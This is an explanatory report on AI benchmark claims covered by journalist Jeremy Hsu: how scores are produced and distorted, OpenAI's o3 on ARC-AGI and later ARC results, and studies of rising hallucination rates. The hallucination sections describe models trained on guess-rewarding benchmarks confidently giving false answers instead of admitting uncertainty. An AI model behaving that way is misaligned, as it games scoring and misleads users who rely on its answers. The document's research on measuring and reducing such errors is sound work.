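# Jeremy Hsu's New Scientist reporting on AI capabilities and benchmark claims

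## Who Jeremy Hsu is and what a benchmark score can show

Jeremy Hsu is a New York journalist who covers science and technology. He reported on technology for New Scientist, a British weekly magazine, from June 2022, and by April 2026 he was writing for the technology news site Ars Technica. At New Scientist he wrote about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which are trained on text to predict what comes next. Among other topics, he covered how OpenAI's o3 model did on a reasoning test, whether newer chatbots make more factual errors than older ones, and how well chatbots diagnose patients. The claims in all three cases rest on test scores, and the meaning of a score depends heavily on how the test was built and run.

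The text of Hsu's New Scientist articles was not available, so this report relies on the original studies, company documents and pages that paraphrase and discuss the articles. It can therefore assess the claims Hsu reported on, but not how he wrote about them.

### Career

Hsu studied the history and sociology of science at the University of Pennsylvania, then took a master's degree in journalism at New York University, in its science, health and environmental reporting programme. Space.com's author page *Jeremy Hsu* gives these details and says he joined Space.com and Live Science as a senior writer in 2010. Most of his articles there are about spacecraft, satellites and planets. He was later editor-in-chief of the company Indicate Media.

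AI became a larger part of his work as a magazine contributor. Hakai Magazine's *Jeremy Hsu*, a contributor's note, describes his recent focus as deep learning (training many-layered neural networks, the technique behind LLMs) and the effects of automation on society. Some of his stories covered institutions. Discover Magazine's *Content by Jeremy Hsu* lists stories on Google's decision not to renew a military AI contract and on a boycott threat that ended a "killer robot" project. Other stories covered what AI systems could do. Scientific American's *Jeremy Hsu* page includes stories on a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, a contest for programs that learn to play Minecraft from examples, and models that predicted Alzheimer's disease from writing samples.

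Hsu started as a technology reporter at New Scientist in June 2022, according to The Org, a directory of company staff. Its entry still lists that job as current, which looks out of date. On 17 April 2026, Ars Technica (2026) ran a story under his byline about satellite images suggesting that nearly 40% of US data centre projects due that year might miss their completion dates. Syndicated pieces in the same feed name another outlet in the byline, but this one doesn't, so he seems to have written it for Ars Technica.

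The date he left New Scientist is less certain. Scientific American's list of his articles shows nothing between a piece marking ten years since the Fukushima accident, which would be 2021, and two stories on satellite collisions and data centres in orbit. The image files for those two stories are time-stamped December 2025. This would fit a departure before the end of 2025, but it is weak evidence because staff reporters sometimes write for other magazines.

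Any stories Hsu wrote for New Scientist about AI in mathematics or scientific research are not documented here. Another reporter, Alex Wilkins, wrote the magazine's 2025 story about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Its creators write or collect the tasks, set the correct answer to each, and decide what counts as a match. A tester then gives the system every task and marks each reply. The score is the average mark, (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n, where n is the number of tasks and s_i is the mark on task i. If each mark is either 0 or 1, the score is the share of tasks the system got right.

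The formula leaves out most of the decisions that affect the score. The tester has to choose how to word the instructions, whether to include worked examples, whether the system may use a calculator or search the web, how many tries it gets, and how to mark a reply such as "B, or possibly C". If the answers are free text, the marker may be a person, a program that looks for an exact match, or another LLM, and these will not always agree. Two laboratories can run the same benchmark on the same model and publish scores several points apart even if neither has made a mistake.

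A percentage score alone leaves a lot open. Suppose a chemistry benchmark has 400 questions with four options each, and a model answers 312 correctly, for a score of 78%. Blind guessing would get about 25%. If the model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Setting that equal to 0.78 gives k of about 0.71, so on this rather crude picture the model knows about 71% of the answers.

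The score also has sampling error, because the 400 questions are only a sample of the chemistry questions the author could have written. The standard error is the square root of 0.78 × 0.22 / 400, or about 2.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 82%. Another model that scores 80% may be no better. Comparing the two models question by question narrows the uncertainty somewhat, since a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, but a published table of percentages doesn't allow that comparison.

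The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. According to Scientific American's summary of the Alzheimer's story, the models predicted onset of the disease "with 70 percent accuracy". If half the people in a test sample go on to develop the disease, a coin toss scores about 50%, so 70% is better than chance. If only one in ten does, a program that answers "no" every time scores 90%, so 70% is poor. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. A related problem arises when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, because guessing then never lowers the score. This matters when measuring hallucination, meaning an answer that an AI presents as true but that is false or unsupported by its source.

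A score also needs something to compare it with. A poker match against professionals provides a direct comparison, because the players win or lose money against each other. A benchmark score has to be compared with the scores of earlier systems or of people who took the same test. The meaning of a human score of 85% depends on whether the people were specialists with an hour per question or volunteers paid a small fee to finish quickly.

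### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or answers. It mostly happens by accident. Researchers publish a benchmark online, people discuss the questions on forums, and a developer later collects a large part of the web as training text. The model can then reproduce an answer from that text and get the same credit as if it had worked the answer out.

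In another invented case, a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model's training data included 50 of them with their answers. The model answers 90 of the 150 unseen questions correctly (60%) and 48 of the 50 seen ones (96%), so the developer reports a score of 138 out of 200, or 69%. On new questions of the same difficulty, the model would score about 60%. A rival model with no contamination that scores 64% would rank lower in the published table, although it would do better on questions that were in neither model's training data.

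The inflation is c × (m − a), where c is the contaminated share of the test, m is the accuracy on seen questions and a is the accuracy on unseen ones. In the example that is 0.25 × 0.36, or 9 points. The same leak therefore raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would gain 16.5 points from those 50 questions, and a model at 90% would gain only 1.5. Finding leaked questions is also not enough to dismiss a score. The model in the example would have answered about 30 of the 50 correctly anyway, so the leak accounts for only 18 of its 48 correct answers on them.

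Detecting contamination is difficult from outside because developers seldom publish their training data. Those who have the data can search it for the exact text of the questions, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can write fresh questions in the same style and see whether the model's score falls. The new questions may be harder, so a good version of this test also gives both sets to people or older models. Keeping the questions secret is the best protection, but testing a model through its developer's online service still sends the questions to the developer.

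An effect similar to contamination can occur even when no test questions leak. If a team trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that does best on a public benchmark, part of that version's lead will be luck on those particular questions.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On a test of 200 questions, scores of 94%, 95% and 96% each differ from the next by two correct answers. The standard error on each score is about 1.5 points, so a different set of questions could easily change the order of the three models.

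The practical maximum score is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes, so near the top of the scale a higher score can be a reason for suspicion. If 40 answers in a key of 1,000 are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 96%. A system that scored 99% would have to match at least 30 of the wrong answers, which is hard to explain unless it had been exposed to the key or had picked up the same errors from the same sources.

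Percentage scores also become harder to interpret as they approach 100%. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a system's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them, but both appear on a chart as five points. The second change probably matters much more to somebody who wants to leave a system unsupervised. Readers who look only at the height of the line will tend to conclude that progress has slowed at the point where the test can no longer measure it.

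The usual response is to write a harder benchmark, often by discarding the questions that current models can answer. Low scores at launch therefore partly reflect this selection, and a rapid rise afterwards is less surprising than it looks. Changing the test also interrupts the record of progress, because 40% on the new benchmark can't be placed on the same scale as 95% on the old one.

### Unequal computing budgets

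A system's score depends on how much computation the tester lets it use on each task. This matters more for reasoning models, LLMs trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. The same model can write a few hundred words of reasoning or many thousands, and can attempt a problem once or hundreds of times.

A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt should score about 30% when it gets a single attempt per problem. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and gives credit when any of them is right, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Whether the higher score is fair depends on the use. A programmer with a reliable automatic check can run ten candidate programs and keep one that passes, so the 97% reflects how often the programmer would get a working program. A person who asks for legal advice ten times has no such check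 and wouldn't know which answer to trust.

A tester can also take the most common answer from several attempts. On a yes-or-no question where the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 independent attempts is right about 75% of the time, and over 101 attempts about 98%. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favors, so if the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote over 11 attempts is right about 25% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts by one model tend to share the same mistakes, so the real gains are smaller than those calculated here.

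An expensive result can still be legitimate, but a score of 85% at $100 per task and a score of 80% at $1 per task do not show which model is better. Comparing the models requires either equal budgets or a plot of score against cost. This applies directly to o3's result on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Low scores can also mislead, because a tester who gives a model too little room to reason, or words the instructions badly, can easily report that it lacks an ability it has.

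### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A score can be free of contamination, far from the ceiling and obtained on a fair budget, and still not support the claim someone bases on it. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have long had to argue that a set of answers represents it.

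Exam scores are hard to interpret for LLMs partly because exams written for people assume experience and skills that people usually have. A candidate who passes a medical licensing exam has normally also examined patients, and one who can recall the right drug can usually also hold a conversation, so the exam doesn't need to test these things. There is no reason to assume that a system trained on text also has them if it passes. Exam questions also list the relevant symptoms, while a patient may not mention the important one until asked.

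Models can also find shortcuts. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test tends to be the longest, a model can score above chance without understanding the question. Testers can check for this by deleting the questions and showing the model only the options. If it still gets, say, 41% where guessing would give 25%, some of its ordinary score comes from the way the test was written. Testers can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the names in a word problem or the order of the options. A large drop in the score suggests that the model was relying on superficial features of the question.

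Anyone who calls a set of puzzles a reasoning test needs evidence that systems which do well on the puzzles also do well on other work that requires reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond the tasks tested, the more evidence it needs. Perhaps the claim that goes furthest is that a score on one test shows artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's, because definitions of AGI differ and no single set of tasks covers any of them. Researchers can often check narrower claims more directly by measuring the activity itself. If they want to know whether a chatbot can take a patient's history, they can have it take one, although this is slower and more expensive than marking an exam.

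## OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI reasoning test

Hsu's New Scientist story about o3 was headlined "OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning – but it's still not AGI". The claim that o3 aced the test needs different evidence from the claim that it was not AGI.

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 without giving a release date. Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* that some people immediately asked whether the company had reached AGI. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI, replied the same day that it had not, though he called the model "very impressive" and a big milestone.

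### How an ARC-AGI puzzle works

An ARC-AGI task contains example pairs of grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In the invented task below, letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells. Most real tasks use larger grids.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
. . .     . . .      B . .     B . .      . . G     ? ? ?
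. R .  →  . R .      . . .  →  B . .      . Y .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     . R .      . . .     B . .      . . .     ? ? ?
```

In the first example, a red cell stays where it is and the cell beneath it turns red. At least two rules fit this: "copy each coloured cell one step down" and "extend each coloured cell down to the bottom edge". The second example rules out copying, which would have coloured only the middle cell of the left column. The solver applies the remaining rule to the test grid, which has two coloured cells instead of one, in colours that don't appear in the examples. The answer is correct only if every cell is right, with the right-hand column green from top to bottom and the middle column yellow from its second cell down.

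The puzzles need almost no knowledge and each has a different rule, so memorising old answers helps a system little. This made ARC-AGI unusually hard for LLMs. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024.

### What o3 scored and what it cost

Chollet reported the o3 results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 unpublished "semi-private" tasks and 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction, it ran each set at two levels of computing power.

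| Test set | Attempts per task | Score | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 | $27 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | $8,880 | $22 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | $760,000 | $1,900 |

The 75.7% run met the $10,000 cost limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard and took first place. The 87.5% run far exceeded that limit. On the semi-private set, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments LLMs read and write) per attempt at both settings, so the extra money there paid for about 170 times as many attempts rather than longer reasoning in each. Chollet did not explain how the system chose a final answer from 1,024 attempts.

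The expensive run gained 11.8 points for an additional $453,320, or about $38,000 per point, more than 1,000 times the roughly $35 per point spent on the first 75.7. On the public set, each additional task solved cost roughly $22,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, which would come to $500 for the whole semi-private set.

All these costs are estimates, because OpenAI had not published a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize later recalculated them using the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, about $600 per million tokens, and then the price of o3-pro, $80 per million. The third row of its table still shows a total of $66,772, apparently left over from the o1-pro calculation. The $8,880 above uses the o3-pro price instead. At the o1-pro price, the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000, twice the leaderboard limit.

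OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. Those tasks are separate from the 100 semi-private ones, so this isn't the usual kind of contamination, where test answers leak. The training would still have taught o3 the format and the kinds of rule that come up often. ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training to compare, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many points the training added.

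### Chollet's case for an advance that fell short of AGI

Chollet's praise for an OpenAI model was unexpected. In an August 2024 conference talk, which the Effective Altruism Forum posted as *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that LLMs had fundamental weaknesses that larger models would not remove, and that their apparent progress in weak areas came from brittle fixes.

Chollet's explanation of o3 builds on that view. He thinks of an ordinary LLM as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves the program that fits it best, and the model runs it. This works well for familiar tasks but badly for new ones, which may need a program that isn't in the store. To solve a new task, a system must combine pieces it already has into a new program while working on it. Chollet believed o3 could do this by searching through many possible chains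 of reasoning, probably with a second model judging which were promising. He said this was speculation, since OpenAI hadn't described how o3 worked.

The scores fit Chollet's account reasonably well. The GPT series rose only from 0% to 5% over four years as the models grew larger, and then o3, which was trained to reason, scored 75.7%. But the scores can't establish how o3 made that jump. The account is also convenient for Chollet, because treating o3 as something beyond the LLM paradigm meant that its success did not count against his earlier prediction about LLMs. Someone who regards o3 as an LLM with extra training would probably say that its success seriously weakened the prediction.

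François Chollet argued that o3 wasn't AGI. It failed some tasks that people find very easy, including about 9% of the public set even at the expensive setting. Its "programs" were written in ordinary language, so it could not run them to check the result, as it could with computer code. He also believed it depended on examples of reasoning that humans had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero can learn a board game by playing against itself. He expected o3 to score below 30% on a forthcoming second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person with no training would get over 95%.

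These reasons reflected a general criterion. Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. No single benchmark can show that this criterion has been met, because a perfect score shows only that one set of tasks is no longer hard for AI, and the designers can try to write another that is.

### Does heavy computing defeat the purpose?

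If ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system adapts to something new, then a system that needs 1,024 attempts at a child's puzzle may be passing it in the wrong way, perhaps by trying rules until one fits. ARC Prize's own standards support this objection. Its notes to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources, not just solving them.

The test was also more open to brute force than its reputation suggested. Chollet acknowledged that simple programs that enumerate possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier. A large ensemble of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's contest on the data science site Kaggle had scored 81% on another private set. Few people would credit that ensemble with general reasoning, so a high ARC-AGI score was weaker evidence of such reasoning than the phrase "a test of AI reasoning" implies.

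Chollet replied that nobody could have got o3's results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. This was his judgement, as he didn't include a run of GPT-4 or GPT-4o on a matching budget. The cheaper o3 run seems a better answer to the objection. With six attempts per task, o3 had little chance of succeeding by trying every possibility, yet it scored about fifteen times as much as GPT-4o. Chollet conceded that even this run cost around five times as much as a person, but he expected the price to fall quickly. ARC Prize required every reported result to include its cost.

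The objection therefore counts much more against the 87.5% score than against the 75.7% score. The higher score shows that more attempts help, but it is weak evidence of human-like skill.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one ARC Prize had tested. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the public version could use less computing power, accepted images as well as text, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, though its training data probably included some of the tasks that were available online.

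This version scored 41% on the original test's semi-private tasks at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left that score off the leaderboard because the tasks it finished first tended to be easier. On ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles each combine several rules, the released o3 scored 1.9% at low and 2.9% at medium.

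The version of o3 sold in April was much weaker at solving puzzles than the one announced in December. It isn't possible to tell how much of the drop came from less computing, the missing ARC training or other changes to the model. The ARC-AGI-2 scores were far below the 30% in Chollet's forecast, but his forecast was about the December version with heavy computing, so the scores don't strictly test it.

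### Newer models and newer tests

The December 2024 scores are now of historical interest. ARC Prize's *Results* has the following figures for some later models.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 (the original) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
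| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Ten of the listed entries score exactly 98.5% on the original test, which suggests that they all fail on the same one or two tasks. That test no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, and ARC-AGI-2 barely does. Small teams have also caught up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that the winner of that year's contest, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a system that anyone can run offline, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%.

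ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games. The system gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it.

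The dispute then moved from computing to memory. A model plays these games through a harness, the software that passes it each screen and sends back its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that this held GPT-5.6 back. OpenAI's own harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. ARC Prize has since run models both ways. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the version with OpenAI's features. The top scores in the table above come from the version with those features. In the standard harness, Faisal reported, GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

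Both scores are reasonable measures. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. But a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so it is hard to see why a model should have to forget. The objection about brute force is also much weaker now. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for its 62.7% run. In a run at its maximum reasoning setting with OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

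### Whether Chollet has changed his mind

Chollet has changed his forecast for AGI more than his judgment of current systems. After o3's release, he still compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) described reasoning systems as comparable in importance to the invention of LLMs but maintained that AGI would need new ideas. After Astra's results, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

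OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare an "AGI era" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*), but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for LLMs, called the model a genuine advance but similarly expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On the other side, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes the fair complaint that independent critics have moved the definition of AGI towards superintelligence.

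The original ARC-AGI format, introduced in 2019, lasted about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal said it will target tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people don't find it easy to come up with those either. If the designers have to go that far to find something AI can't do, the tasks Chollet's criterion depends on, which are easy for people and hard for AI, may be close to running out, at least among puzzles on a screen.

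The headline's claim that o3 was "still not AGI" has held up better than its claim that the model "aced" the test. "Aced" was fair for the 87.5% score but generous for the 75.7%, and both scores came from a version of o3 that OpenAI never released. The larger point behind the word has held up, since models trained to reason went on to solve the whole test and its successor. But "still not AGI" was right about the December model and even more clearly right about the released o3, which failed 97% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Chollet said o3 was not AGI because AI still failed at puzzles people find easy, a reason that is much weaker for the models of late 2026 than it was for o3.

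## Whether reasoning models make more factual errors

In 2025 New Scientist ran a story headlined "AI hallucinations are getting worse – and they're here to stay". Hsu probably wrote it, but the byline is unconfirmed. The headline contains two claims, that error rates were rising and that errors can't be eliminated, and either could be true without the other.

Other outlets ran similar headlines that spring. According to The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse*, errors had been falling as companies improved their products, but rose with the newest reasoning models. Metz and Weise (2025) quoted Amr Awadallah, who runs the AI company Vectara, in the New York Times story *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse*: "Despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate".

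### What OpenAI measured

Much of the evidence for a rise in errors came from OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) described its safety tests of o3 and o4-mini in a system card, which included results on two sets of questions. SimpleQA contains about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. Both are meant to provoke hallucinations, so their error rates don't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use.

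| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

The figures reported in the press match those in OpenAI's system card, but OpenAI didn't say what the hallucination rate is a percentage of. If accuracy and hallucination rate covered only the questions a model attempted, they should add up to about 100%, but o1's PersonQA figures add up to 63%. Most likely, both are percentages of all questions, and the model declined to answer the rest. If so, o1 declined 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 only 8%.

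For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", but added that it didn't know the cause. The pattern also holds if the hallucination rate is the share of attempted answers that were wrong, which is the other plausible reading. o1 would then have attempted about 56 questions in 100 and got 9 wrong, while o3 would have attempted 88 and got 29 wrong.

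The rise from 44% to 51% on SimpleQA is too large to be sampling error, which is under one percentage point for a test of that size. PersonQA is harder to judge because it is OpenAI's internal test. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the company seemed to have published no further details of it, and he doubted that the change from 16% to 33% deserved dozens of headlines (Willison, 2025).

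The o4-mini model gave fewer right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones, so its errors can't be explained only by a greater willingness to answer. OpenAI attributed the results to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge. Comparing it with o1 therefore doesn't separate the effect of being newer from the effect of being smaller.

The card also doesn't support blaming reasoning itself, because o1 was a reasoning model too. *OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) gives PersonQA hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, neither of which had reasoning training. In order of release, the rates for OpenAI's larger models fell from 30% (GPT-4o) to 16% (o1), then rose to 19% (GPT-4.5) and 33% (o3), which is close to GPT-4o's rate.

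### How answering more often changes the score

In a hypothetical example, two models with identical knowledge take a test of 100 questions. Both have fairly high confidence in their answers to 50 questions, and 90% of those answers are right. Both have low confidence in their answers to another 30, of which 40% would be right, and no basis for answering the last 20. The cautious model answers only the first 50, while the bold model also answers the next 30.

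| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 57 |
| Wrong | 5 | 23 |
| Declined | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 5% | 23% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 10% | 29% |
| Right minus wrong | 40 | 34 |

The bold model would be 12 points ahead on a leaderboard based on accuracy, but a headline based on errors could describe it as hallucinating more than four times as often. Both would be correct, but they wouldn't show that the two models have exactly the same knowledge.

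Which model is better depends on whether the user checks its answers. Somebody who checks every answer might prefer the bold model's 57 correct leads to the cautious model's 45, while somebody who acts on the answers without checking would be better off with the cautious model. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the hunches aren't worth having, since 18 of the 30 are wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones on PersonQA also puts o3 slightly behind o1, 26 to 31. OpenAI's explanation is therefore a reasonable account of what changed, but the change can still do harm.

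### Recalling facts and summarising a text

PersonQA and SimpleQA test whether a model can recall facts. Other tests give the model a document and check whether its summary contradicts the document or adds anything to it. Vectara has run a leaderboard for this kind of test since 2023. In results that circulated in April 2025, based on about 1,000 public documents, the hallucination rate was 1.5% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for GPT-4.5 and 0.8% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

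The reasoning model did best here, but the gap of about 15 faulty summaries to 8 could be chance. The ranking can differ from that on a recall test because a small model that recalls few birthdays can still summarise a page faithfully when the facts are in front of it. A model with broad knowledge may also add a true detail that isn't in the document, which counts as a hallucination in a summarising test.

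Reasoning also helps with some errors more than others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

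These tests also have measurement problems. Vectara originally used a trained detection model to find unsupported statements. Its paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the limitations of such detectors and introduces an LLM judge that draws on examples labelled by people. If the true error rate is around 1%, a detector that wrongly flags one good summary in a hundred would roughly double the measured rate. Vectara later moved to a harder set of articles that it keeps private, so its newer rates aren't comparable with the older ones.

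### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Developers who select or train models to score well on these benchmarks will tend to get models that guess.

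They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable answer containing hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that training can also discourage models from admitting uncertainty, because developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

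OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, includes a real version of the 100-question example. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini would rank first on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

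Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. At 75%, the cautious model in the invented test would score 45 − 15 = 30, and the bold one 57 − 69 = −12. They want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a few specialist hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

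Training experiments support the idea that rewards control how often models guess. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that gives a model the full reward for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer before this training. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions on one recall test, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Per 100 questions, it gave roughly 50 fewer wrong answers and about four fewer right ones. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" also cut wrong answers on maths problems without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

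I don't know of comparable evidence about o3. These experiments show that changing the reward changes how often a model guesses, but OpenAI hasn't published how it rewarded o3 for declining to answer. The incentive to guess is a plausible cause of the rise in errors on PersonQA, but it can't be the whole explanation, because o1 was developed when the field used much the same benchmarks and it guessed far less.

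### Whether errors are inevitable

The formal results concern base models, which have learned from a large body of text but haven't yet had the later training that turns them into chatbots. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible errors. The base model takes the test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

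error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when recognising) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid responses and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far the probabilities it assigns depart from the true frequencies.

The factor of 2 arises because the E errors share half of the recognition test, so each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of it. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it must give that statement a probability above 1/E, so it writes the statement at least twice as often as the statement appears in the test. The subtracted terms allow for true statements that the model wrongly rejects. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements will therefore get at least about 19% wrong when it writes them.

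The new result extends an earlier proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. Real training text contains many mistakes, but these bounds would hold even if it contained none.

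The bounds don't extend to every chatbot. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", and give the counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated as a model of language, and later training can make a chatbot badly calibrated too. In its summary, OpenAI accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, although The Decoder reported nearly the opposite in *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*.

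The counterexample settles the logical point, but that program would have little practical use. Other theorists, including Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, have studied what a model gives up by avoiding errors. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can thus avoid errors by saying less, but how much less matters in practice. The Qwen3-8B result suggests that a model can make the first large reduction in errors while giving up few correct answers. To remove the last few errors, it would probably have to withhold many correct answers for each wrong one it avoids.

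Some researchers still regard errors as built in. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, calls them "structurally inevitable" and expects them to persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. But the proof by Kalai and colleagues applies to any system fitted to the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts the next word, and later training can move a model away from that distribution.

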